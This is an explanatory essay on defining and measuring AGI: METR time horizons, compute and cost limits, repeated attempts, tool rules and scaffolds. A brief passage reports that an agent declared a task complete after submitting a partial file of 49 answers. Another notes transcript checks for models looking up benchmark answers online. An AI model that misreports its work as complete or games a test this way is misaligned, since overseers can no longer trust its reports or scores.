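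The one-week figure is less certain than the trend because the human times for the very long tasks are estimates. Horizons were already uncertain on the old tasks when METR had not timed anyone doing them.

METR also tested work that requires judgment and that a program can't check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

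A likely reason is the way developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer. It is harder to use when nobody can define success precisely, or when it takes months to learn whether a decision, such as choosing a research direction, was right. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

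These results cover only two kinds of task that require judgment, and many professionals would also fail to design an evaluation that METR's own staff would want to use. But task length doesn't easily explain the results. Scoring a philosophical argument surely takes a person much less than a week, yet models that can finish week-long programming tasks still score these arguments worse than people do.

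### Does ten times longer mean equally harder?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. They replaced log2(human time) in the equation with a flexible curve fitted to the data. They used the same curve for every AI system and required only that longer tasks not be easier on average.

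The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On these tasks, half-hour work is hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute work. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. For software, thresholds of 2 and 30 minutes would be almost the same standard, while the same proportional increase further up Ngo's ladder would require much more improvement.

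To check that the flat stretch was not an artifact of the fit, they divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They also built a more detailed version that estimates each task's difficulty and accounts for the fact that repeated runs tend to agree. Both versions predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era systems, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. All the fits nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the correction changes the early part of the chart more than the recent part.

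The analysis also partly supports METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian calculated an ability score for each system from its successes and failures. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons were visibly further from METR's. So the chart seems to rank and space AI systems well by their ability on these tasks, but its labels in minutes are doubtful.

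That matters more for the new, longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue beyond the 30 hours or so that the old tasks covered. Going from a one-day horizon to a one-week horizon could take little improvement if week-long tasks are hardly more difficult than day-long ones, but it would be a very large advance if they are much more difficult.

### Why an eight-hour horizon is not eight-hour AGI

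METR's tasks come mainly from software and neighbouring fields, whereas Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks. An eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks therefore doesn't show that an AI can do a day's work in other fields, though people often read it that way. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

The usual figure also requires success only half the time. If β is 0.7, an AI with an eight-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about two hours. An employer who needs dependable work would care more about the two-hour figure.

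This comparison is a little unfair to the AI, because people given eight hours for an eight-hour task would often fail too. The eight hours is a middle value of the times taken by people who succeeded. If those times are spread evenly around it on a logarithmic scale, half of the successful people needed longer than eight hours, and others never finished. Fewer than half of the people METR hires might therefore complete such a task within eight hours. On METR's tasks, a 50% success rate could already match or beat a typical professional with a strict time limit. Ngo's definition requires that kind of comparison, which METR's curve does not directly show.

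Those professionals are also newcomers to the work. METR describes its two-hour tasks as work a new hire or freelance contractor could complete in two hours. Someone who has maintained the program for years might need only an hour to fix a fault that takes a newcomer all day, because they remember why a colleague wrote the code that way. An AI with an eight-hour horizon can do about half of what the newcomer does in a day, which may be only a small part of what the experienced colleague does.

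The scoring also favours AI. METR's tasks have clear criteria that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people and standards that no program can apply. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. For example, a new feature can pass every test and still be so badly organised that no team would accept it.

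### Horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google

Internal data from AI companies show roughly how large these differences are. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers research tasks that people at the company gave to its agents. In October the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models.

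A 46% success rate on tasks of that length suggests a 50% horizon of two to two and a half hours. If the working week in METR's update is also a 50% horizon, it is roughly 17 times as long.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much bigger gap when comparing horizons at 80% success. Naam's benchmark-based estimate for the best models on 1 September is 26.7 hours, which he calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. He takes Google's data from its model card for Gemini 4 Argon. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When he compares each company's figure with an estimate for the same model, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. About three-quarters of the bigger ratios therefore comes from comparing the best models with the companies' figures for different models.

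The smaller ratios are still very large, but their benchmark figures are extrapolations from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measurements, and METR did not produce them. The index combines many benchmarks into one score that has no connection to human time, so any mistake in converting that score into hours carries over into the ratios.

Choosing 80% also makes the gap look larger, because success seems to depend much less on task length in OpenAI's data than in METR's. On a curve with β at 0.7, agents that succeed 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks would succeed on only about a fifth of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed nearly half. They must therefore fail at many short tasks and succeed at many long ones, as the wide difference between monitoring and serving code would suggest. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that also found human time to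 be a poor guide to AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. Researchers sometimes ask for things that cannot be done, such as finding a fault that isn't there. If 15% of requests were like that, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Impossible requests would lower an 80% horizon much more than a 50% one. METR's tasks are less affected, since most have been completed by at least one person.

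The human baseline probably differs as well. OpenAI's researchers know their own projects, so a task that would take them two hours might take one of METR's contractors all day. If so, some of the gap would remain even if the agents did equally well in both settings. But Naam is right that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, and the company data are better evidence about what agents can do in a real research job.

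The data are less clear about his other claim, that capability on real work is growing much more slowly than the charts predict. He bases it on OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October, but OpenAI's figures for two-to-four-hour tasks suggest faster growth. If β is 0.7, a rise from 23% to 46% in seven months means that the horizon doubled about every four and a half to five months. If β is 0.4, which is closer to what the internal figures imply, it doubled in less than three months, faster than in METR's update. Both results assume that researchers gave the agents the same mix of tasks in October as in March, but they may well have assigned harder work as the agents improved.

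## How much time and computation the machine may use

An AI with a two-hour time horizon might spend five minutes on a two-hour task or work on it all night, and the run might cost ten cents or a thousand dollars. A definition of AGI can limit the machine's side in several ways:

- Clock time runs from start to finish, as it would for a person.
- Tokens are a rough guide to how much computation the model uses.
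- Money covers the tokens at list price, plus any paid tools.
- Attempts are fresh starts on the same task.
- Copies are instances of the model that work at the same time.

With enough copies, a system can do a lot of work in little clock time. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, although CNN reported that a former Copenhagen researcher considered it essentially the same as his team's unpublished finding. If every agent ran throughout, the search took 950 × 21 = 19,950 agent-hours, or about ten years at 2,000 working hours a year. An agent-hour isn't worth a fixed number of human hours, so this gives only the scale of the effort. A one-day limit on clock time would have allowed the whole search, while a limit of 24 agent-hours would have stopped it after about a minute and a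 half.

Clock time also includes delays unrelated to the model's ability, such as waiting for a scoring program. For both reasons, *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) measures long research runs by the total tokens the agents read and write. This works well for comparing runs of the same model but less well across models, because one model's token can take far more computation than another's.

### Equal time, equal cost and no limit

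If a contest allows equal clock time, the machine gets the same hours as the person but may use any number of copies. If it allows equal cost, the machine gets only as much computation as the person's pay would buy. Ngo's t-AGI limits neither the machine's clock time nor its cost.

Which model is best can depend on whether time or money is limited. *cua-speedrun* (2026) compares 21 combinations of model and settings on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long tasks in ordinary computer programs. GPT-6 Astra had the best score for any given amount of time, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 were cheaper options. The benchmark's own paper, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), found that among earlier models, GPT-5.5 was the better choice with few tokens and Claude Opus was better if cost didn't matter. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a test of cybersecurity work, Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly on small budgets because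 its tokens were expensive, but it could beat the other models with a large enough budget.

A limit on tokens is not interchangeable with a limit on spending. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra used about a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of coding benchmarks. But OpenAI charges two and a half times as much per token for Astra. At their highest settings, the two therefore cost about the same, and Astra scored two points higher. A token limit would favour Astra much more than a spending limit would.

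A model with cheaper tokens can cost more per success. *OpenRUA* (2026) had language models control robots and divided the total cost by the number of successes. Claude Sonnet 5 had the cheapest tokens of the three Claude models tested, but it succeeded only 24% of the time and cost $93.30 per success. Fable 5.1 succeeded 75% of the time, in far fewer turns, and cost $11.20 per success. A higher reasoning setting can also reduce the total cost. On ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold, ARC Prize paid $48,090 for Astra to score 38.6% at medium reasoning effort, but only $26,098 for it to score 62.7% at maximum effort, because it finished the games in fewer actions.

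### OpenAI's o3 at two prices

The best-known case of a score that depended on the amount of computation is from December 2024, when ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1. In this benchmark, the solver sees a few coloured grids, works out the rule that transforms them, and applies it to a new grid. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for two levels of computation on the same 100 tasks.

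| Samples per task | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

ARC Prize's target score for its main prize was 85%, which o3 reached on the larger budget but not on the smaller one. Paying a person cost about $5 per task, enough for about one attempt by o3. ARC Prize didn't test o3 on that budget.

At both levels o3 used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra money paid for more attempts rather than longer ones. Many of these attempts must have run in parallel, because computation rose about 172-fold while the time per task rose only about tenfold.

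The dollar figures for the run are much less stable than its count of 5.7 billion tokens. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, ARC Prize first estimated that the expensive setting cost around $3,000 per task, and later that it might cost $30,000. The current estimate of $4,560 uses the price of o3-pro, a related product. OpenAI released a different version of o3 from the one ARC Prize had tested, so the tested version never had a market price.

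After this test, ARC Prize required every score to be reported with its cost. Its *Leaderboard* now plots score against cost. The leaderboard's notes still list a limit of $10,000 per run, which Astra's run exceeded. ARC Prize's contest limits entries to $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this year's best entry scored 91.25% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, compared with 24.03% for last year's winner.

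Costs on the original benchmark have fallen even faster. In July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at two cents per task, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. It beat o3's best score at less than 1/200,000 of the cost, and at 1/250 of the cost of a person. Some of the improvement may come from training on similar puzzles, which have been public since 2019, but OpenAI had also trained o3 on most of the public training set.

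### What repeated attempts can do

The effect of extra attempts is easy to calculate if they are independent. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of solving a task on each try. It fails one try with probability 0.7 and all five tries with probability 0.7^5, or about 17%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%.

Generating several answers helps the system only if something can pick out the correct one. If each answer has a 30% chance of being right and the system submits one of five at random, it is still right 30% of the time.

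A set of tests can choose among a system's attempts at a program, and a proof checker can choose among its attempts at a formal proof. The checker has to be accurate. Suppose it passes every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten, and the system submits the first answer that passes. If 30 out of 100 tries are right, those 30 pass along with 7 of the 70 wrong ones, so only 81% of the passing answers are right. With five tries, the system submits a right answer 73% of the time, and no number of tries can raise that above 81%.

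Without a checker, the system can submit its most common answer. This works when wrong answers differ from one another. But if the same mistake turns up in 40% of tries and the right answer in 30%, more tries make the system more likely to submit the mistake. When the task is to write a business plan or choose a research direction, every try may give a different answer, and there may be no quick way to check any of them. A large budget therefore helps much more on tasks with checkable answers, and a benchmark of such tasks will overstate what the same budget achieves elsewhere.

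The formula also shows how the choice of contest can determine the verdict. Suppose an expert charges $200 for two hours and solves the task 70% of the time. Each of the system's tries takes half an hour, costs $100 and succeeds 30% of the time. Suppose also that a perfect checker is available.

| Contest | Tries | System's success | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal clock time, one copy | 4 | 76% | System |
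| Equal cost | 2 | 51% | Expert |
| No limit, stopping at 20 tries | 20 | 99.9% | System |

Take away the checker, and the expert wins all three.

Real attempts are less independent than this. METR's repeated runs usually all succeeded or all failed on a given task. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks. Taking the best of several fresh attempts solved 80.0% of them with 1,000 tokens and 77.8% with 5,000, a difference within the noise. If every task had an 80% chance of being solved at the smaller budget, five times as many tries should have solved nearly all of them. An agent that revised its work in response to feedback solved only 57.8% with 1,000 tokens, but 93.3% with 5,000 and at least 97.8% with 20,000. The sample is small, but it suggests that an agent sometimes needs new information rather than another try.

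### Who gains more from extra time

People also do better with more time, so a fair comparison has to measure how quickly each side improves. RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, did this for machine-learning research. According to AI CERTs, a company that certifies AI skills, the benchmark's seven tasks include speeding up a program for graphics chips and repairing a damaged part of a model. Experts made 71 attempts in eight-hour sessions. AI agents running on OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same scoring and the same hours on graphics chips as the experts.

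The agents did better than the experts when each side had two hours per task, but the experts did better with eight hours and with 32. Because the sessions lasted eight hours, the 32-hour result combines several attempts and does not show what one person could do in four days. If the threshold for these tasks were beating experts given equal time, the agents would have passed with a two-hour limit but not with an eight-hour one.

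In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) found a similar crossing with much newer models. They used problems whose solutions can always be improved, and rated the best solution so far with Elo, the system that ranks chess players. When the best of n independent attempts by a system competes against the best of m other attempts by the same system, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best overall. The first entry therefore wins with probability n/(n + m), or odds of n to m. Odds of ten to one equal 400 Elo points, so the first entry's lead is 400 × log10(n/m). Making ten times as many independent attempts always adds 400 points, whatever the task.

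An agent that learns as it works should gain more than the 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens that it would get by repeatedly starting again. Several of the four agents, tested on 14 problems, did so at first. But as budgets approached 100 million tokens, all four were gaining less than that when the problems were pooled, though they were still improving. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents commit to an approach early and then find it hard to abandon.

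If so, dividing the budget among several sessions should help. On one packing puzzle, three parallel sessions of the model Kimi K2.7 beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355, equivalent to winning about 82% and 89% of the time. The paper says its rule predicted three sessions, but the rule as written divides 100 million tokens by 38 million and rounds down, which gives two.

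The comparison with people used records from programming contests that last 10 to 14 days. In the one contest where both sides were measured by clock time, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 improved quickly and then levelled off, while the ten best contestants kept improving and overtook them after some days. In RE-Bench, the experts had taken the lead by eight hours, but the tasks and people were different, so the agents' longer lead in the contest does not measure progress. The contest clock also kept running while the contestants slept, and the comparison group was chosen by final ranking, which favours contestants who improved late. The result is good evidence that exceptional people use long periods better than these agents did, but it provides little evidence about the typical expert in Ngo's definition.

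In a newer pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people worked with AI under a time limit. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which shows that changing the model can save an expert several hours. Because everyone had an AI, the pilot can't show whether RE-Bench's experts would still beat an agent working alone.

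### Is computation the bottleneck?

Ngo's view in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* is that computation would rarely limit a system that can do a task at all. Studies from 2026 that plot success against budget give this view mixed support.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the broadest study, covers seven benchmarks. More computation improved results on all of them, but by very different amounts. Models could do substantially better than they did at developers' typical budgets in research-level mathematics, in cybersecurity, and on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The gains were much smaller on health questions and software engineering. At large budgets, newer models did better mainly because they could solve more tasks, and more reliably, not because they used tokens consistently more efficiently. That fits Ngo's expectation that ability matters most.

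A larger budget can also help with some tasks in a field but not others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that agents solved more offensive security challenges when they could spend more, because they had longer to explore and recover from mistakes. Extra spending brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive test.

Some agents fail long before they use up their token budget. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents up to five million tokens to turn their abilities into cheap tools that could do a job at scale. When the researchers removed the limit, some agents that had hit it improved substantially, but most still fell short for other reasons. One agent had submitted a partial file of 49 answers and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

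Extra computation can become very expensive even where it helps. On OSWorld 2.0, the token cost of gaining one more percentage point rose roughly tenfold as agents approached their highest scores. Repeated attempts raise the same problem. A system with a 30% chance of success per try needs five tries to reach an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, while a system with a 1% chance needs about 177. Both systems can do the task "at all", so Ngo's distinction between being able to do a task and being able to afford it is less sharp than it sounds.

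*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) measures this by dividing a team's improvement in score over a single agent by the extra cost. If one agent scores 60 points for $20 and a team scores 66 for $80, the team gains 6 points for an extra $60, or 10 points per $100. A negative figure means the team did worse than the single agent. Unlike a single score, this measure shows whether spending more would help a particular system.

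Ngo is probably right about individual tasks. Even at $4,560 per puzzle, o3 used a tiny share of the world's computing power, and many of the failures in these studies would remain however large the budget. His argument is weaker if AGI is defined as replacing human work, because the cost then applies to every task. A million tasks a day at $4,560 each would cost about $1.7 trillion a year, while people would do them for less than $2 billion. A system could therefore meet Ngo's definition well before it was cheap enough to do much of the work, although prices can fall quickly enough to close such a gap. On ARC-AGI-1, the price of using AI fell from o3's level to well below a person's in 19 months.

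## Which tools the system may use

Majumdar's budget limits how often a machine may call outside tools, but one call can do far more work than another. Ten calls is a tight limit for research on the web, yet far more than enough for a system that needs only a single call to a program that solves the whole problem. A definition of AGI therefore has to specify which tools the system may use as well as how many times it may use them.

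### Five kinds of tool

The kinds below run roughly from those that do the least of a task to those that can do all of it.

| Kind | Examples | What the tool supplies | What success still shows about the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Web search, a set of documents | Facts | It can find, judge and apply information, but may not have known it |
| General computing | A code interpreter, a spreadsheet | Fast, exact execution of instructions | It can work out a method and write it down precisely |
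| Specialised solvers | A chess engine, a protein-design model | Solutions to one type of problem | It can recognise the problem, set it up and use the solution |
| Other AI systems | A second language model | Any part of the work | It can delegate, and perhaps check the result |
| People | A colleague, a contractor | Any part of the work | The same |

The order is only rough, because how much of the work a tool does depends on the task. Looking up a boiling point is a small part of a chemist's work, but a search that finds a posted answer to an exam question does the whole task. One way to check how much the tool contributes is to replace the AI system with a short program that forwards the task to the tool and returns the result. If the program scores as well as the AI system did, the score is no evidence of the system's own ability.

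An AI system's score can include answers from another system. Claude Fable 5 refuses some prompts, and in some tests Claude Opus 4.8 answered them in its place. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when those answers counted, but dropped significantly when testers scored refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, so a substitute could have added up to nine percentage points to its score. A claim about Fable 5 alone has to exclude Opus 4.8's answers, even though a customer who gets a good answer may not care which model wrote it.

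A sensible rule on help from people would let the system ask for information that only the other person has, but not hand over the work being tested. An accountant has to ask a client which receipts were for business, and an AI system doing the same job should be able to ask too. If it could also pay another accountant to prepare the return, almost any program that can send an email and a payment would pass the test.

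### The case for allowing tools

Experts rarely work without tools. Lawyers look up cases and engineers run simulations, so a test that bans these tools does not measure the work they do. This matters most for definitions of AGI based on jobs. OpenAI's standard of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work would make little sense if the system could not use basic software such as spreadsheets.

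Using tools well is also a skill. It means noticing when a tool would help, giving it the right input, spotting bad results and combining tools. If the tools alone determined the score, all models with the same tools would score the same.

A protein-design test gives some evidence that models can perform differently even with the same tools. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), two models designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, and succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that when each model handled all the targets in one session, 26.7% of Claude Mythos Preview's designs bound, compared with 22.6% of Claude Opus 4.8's. Both models worked in Anthropic's Claude Science system, so different tools are unlikely to explain the difference.

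The difference was small, though, and did not hold for every target. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Opus 4.8 succeeded against TNFα, the protein that drugs such as Humira block, while the stronger Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic could not explain why.

### Capability contortions

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, argues for limits on tools. It says that AI systems often use strengths in one area to make up for serious weaknesses in another, which creates a brittle illusion of general ability. The paper calls these workarounds "capability contortions", and its two main examples both involve memory.

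The first is very long contexts. A model that reads an entire codebase at the start of a session can appear to remember the project, but it keeps none of it when the session ends. Hendrycks and his co-authors object that this is inefficient and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and does not scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. At Astra's price of $10 per million input tokens, an assistant that rereads a 500,000-token record for each of 100 daily requests costs $500 a day, before any discount for repeated text.

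The second is retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database and adds what it finds to the model's context. They argue that retrieval hides two weaknesses. One is that models can't reliably recall what they learned in training. A model asked about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign may invent one, although he never campaigned there. A search would prevent the mistake without improving the model's recall. The other is that models have no lasting, updatable memory of their own experiences, and a web search can't make up for this because it can't find, for example, an address that a user mentioned this morning.

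Their tests therefore set a different tool rule for each ability. Search is off for common sense, and all outside tools are off for arithmetic and for remembering short lists. To test long-term storage, the evaluator gives the system something like a phone number, then asks for it in a new session after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, with outside tools off. Search stays on for current affairs, such as who is president. That exception fits poorly with the argument, because people usually know who is president from remembering the news, so search makes up for the kind of memory that the storage tests measure.

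One reply is that people use workarounds too. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's memory. Their example was a man with Alzheimer's disease who always carries a notebook, consults it without hesitation and trusts its contents. If they are right, a model's saved notes could be part of the system's memory, provided the system reliably keeps and uses them. The rule for the storage tests leaves this case open. It bans external tools, with internet search as the example, but does not mention files the system wrote for itself.

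Retrieval can weaken the objection about cost. If the assistant fetches only the 5,000 most relevant tokens for each request, its daily bill falls from $500 to $5. But this works only if the assistant finds the right passage and the record contains what it needs.

METR's November 2026 update found that leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This also challenges the claim about days and weeks, but doesn't refute it, because the machine may need only hours for such a task, and the task may not require remembering conversations from days earlier.

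A workaround for missing memory, such as saved notes, is better judged by whether it fails where real memory would have succeeded. One test in *A Definition of AGI* could help show this. A user corrects the system's writing, and after a week's worth of other experiences the evaluator checks whether the system still follows the user's preferences without a reminder. Evaluators could run this test without saved notes to measure the missing ability, and again with them to see how much its absence matters. A system that passed only with notes would still lack an ability people have, but it would be hard to call its memory an illusion.

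### Two chess engines and a calculator

A language model asked to win a game of chess could call Stockfish, a free engine far stronger than any human player. The win would show only that the model can pass moves back and forth, so banning the engine makes sense. A ban doesn't make sense if the task is to coach a beginner, because Stockfish can find the losing move but the model still has to explain the mistake in terms the beginner understands.

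A model that writes its own chess engine can't just relay moves from an existing one. It has to know the rules, program a search through possible moves, find a way to judge the resulting positions, and fix the bugs. A win is good evidence that the model can program and knows something about chess. It doesn't show that the model could judge a position without the program, so Hendrycks and his co-authors could call this a contortion as well. But the model made up for the weakness with its own programming ability, and if it can do the same for other games, it has a large part of what people mean by general intelligence.

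Chess is a poor test of whether a model can build its own tools, because the code of many engines is public and the model may have seen it in training. A newly invented game is a better test, so the planners that Astra wrote for ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games are more impressive than a chess engine it wrote itself would be.

One arithmetic question in *A Definition of AGI* is to multiply 2,405 by 61. A person who uses a calculator for this shows no arithmetic ability beyond pressing the right keys. Another question asks how many pens Janet has if she starts with 22 green and 10 yellow ones, then buys six bags of nine blue pens and two bags of six red ones. A calculator helps much less here, because the person still has to work out that the total is 22 + 10 + (6 × 9) + (2 × 6). The question therefore tests understanding almost as well with a calculator as without one.

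Even a ban on tools affects people and language models differently. A person without a calculator would use pencil and paper, but a strict ban removes those too. A language model can still write out intermediate steps in its output, which doesn't count as using a tool because the model uses nothing outside itself.

### One exam with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam shows how much difference tools can make. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes it as 2,500 questions by subject experts, with clear answers that a quick internet search can't supply. The exam's official leaderboard excludes tool use, which is one reason Zoom has a separate ranking, *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*.

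| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 points |

*Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, gives the Claude scores. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists the DeepSeek scores, which the company reported itself. If the threshold were 58%, both models would pass only with tools. Tools also shrink the gap between the models from 14.1 points to 4.7.

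With tools, DeepSeek's model correctly answered 30% of the questions it had missed without them, after subtracting any that it newly got wrong. The figure for Mythos Preview was 18%, so DeepSeek's bigger gain is not only a result of having more room to improve. But this doesn't show that DeepSeek's model is better at using tools, because the company did not say which tools the model had.

Anthropic's list is more detailed. Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages, run code and write programs that called its other tools. It could also use up to three million tokens, condensing its context every 50,000 tokens, so some of the 7.9 points may come from working longer. LLM Reference lists another result with the same four tools but a limit of one million tokens, so the label "with tools" covers different conditions.

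Search creates a further problem on a public benchmark because other websites may discuss the questions. Anthropic blocked sources known to do so. It also had Claude Opus 4.6 review every transcript for signs that the model had looked up an answer, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. Without such checks, a model could score well by finding the answers online instead of using expertise. To learn what each tool contributes, evaluators could run the exam without tools, with search only, with code only, and with both.

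### Who designed the proteins?

Credit is harder to divide between a model and a tool when the tool does one stage of a longer job. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, the models can design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Designing a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target, involves finding a shape that fits the target, finding a sequence that will fold into that shape, and choosing which candidates to make in the laboratory.

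In OpenAI's binder experiment, GPT-6.2 did the first of these jobs and specialised models did the other two. *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that 35 of the 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their targets, including at least one for each of the five targets.

Choosing which designs to test can by itself change such a rate a lot. If 2% of designs would bind, and the screening model keeps 80% of those and 10% of the rest, then out of 1,000 designs it keeps 16 that bind and 98 that don't. The success rate in the laboratory is then 14%, seven times the rate without screening. Nobody can therefore tell from the 10.9% alone how good GPT-6.2's shapes were.

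凤凰网科技 compares the result with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model that generates protein shapes. That comparison doesn't settle the question either, because RFdiffusion's developers also used other programs to add sequences and screen candidates, and the targets were not all the same. Anthropic puts the typical rate in today's design campaigns at 10–15%, but those campaigns have different targets too. A fair experiment would use the same targets, sequence model and screening throughout, and vary only whether the shapes came from GPT-6.2, RFdiffusion or, as a control, a simple program. If the simple program's designs bound just as often, little of the success would be due to GPT-6.2.

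OpenAI's other results are better evidence of what the models can do alone. On MotifBench, which tests the design of proteins around a given structural feature, 43.7% of designs by an unreleased OpenAI model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. These scores come from computer evaluation, not laboratory tests. In a second laboratory experiment, the task was to rewrite the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new sequences bound. This 70% success rate is not comparable with the 10.9%, because the task started from existing antibodies rather than from scratch.

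The boundary between a model and its tools can also move. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes OpenAI's earlier protein work, which used GPT-4b micro, a model trained on protein data. If OpenAI gave a future general model the same training, a ban on specialised tools would no longer exclude that expertise, even though it came from much the same training. The boundary matters little for a definition based on work, because human protein designers also use specialised programs and a drug company would judge the model and its tools together by their results.

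### Three rules for a fair comparison

The simplest rule is to give the AI and the people it is compared with the same tools. This would rule out comparing Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results with code against people who had no code interpreter. But the same tool can help one side much more than the other. Most members of the public can't program, and an AI with poor vision gains little from a graphical editor. The comparison also stops being informative when the tool does nearly everything. International correspondence chess allows engines, and most top-level games now end in draws.

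Another option is to let each side use its usual tools, which suits definitions based on jobs. But experts' usual tools now include AI. If an expert may consult the system she is competing against, she can copy its answers and tie, so even a much better system could beat her only on speed or when she overruled it. The threshold would also rise with every new model. A definition can avoid both problems by barring the human side from using AI, or by limiting it to the tools that professionals had in a fixed year, such as 2021.

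The last option is to allow no tools, as *A Definition of AGI* does for many of its tests. This suits a definition based on cognitive ability, but it skews comparisons between models and people. A model has learned much of what a person would look up, so a closed-book test favours it on established facts but puts it at a disadvantage on anything that happened after its training ended.

The tools allowed should depend on whether the definition of AGI is about cognitive ability or work. In a test of cognitive ability, evaluators should remove any tool that supplies the ability being tested and allow the rest. In a test of work, the system and the humans should each have their usual tools, except that the humans should not use AI, and the system should be credited with passing only if the relay fails the same test.

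## Out-of-the-box and scaffolded performance

Two AI systems with the same model and tools can get very different scores, because the scaffold also controls what the model sees, what happens after a mistake and when the work stops. Out-of-the-box performance is what a model achieves with a minimal, general-purpose scaffold. Scaffolded performance is what the same model achieves with a scaffold that people designed to improve its results. In the earlier office-task example, switching from the first kind of scaffold to the second turned a fail into a pass.

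### What a scaffold does during one task

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a calendar program that shows some meetings on the wrong day. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide a scaffold into six parts, which handle observations, context, control, actions, stored state and verification. On the calendar task, the scaffold would do roughly the following:

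1. It builds the context by joining its standing instructions, the bug report and any saved notes into one text, which it sends to the model.
2. It offers tools by including a description of each one, such as a command line or a file editor.
3. It reads the output and carries out any request, such as a search of the code for "timezone".
4. It deals with errors. When a request is garbled or a command fails, it can return the error message, try again or give up.
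5. It summarises. The context grows with every step, so the scaffold may replace the older parts with a summary before the text becomes too long for the model.
6. It stops the run when the model declares the bug fixed or reaches a limit on steps, time or money. Some scaffolds run the tests first and send the model back to work if any fail.

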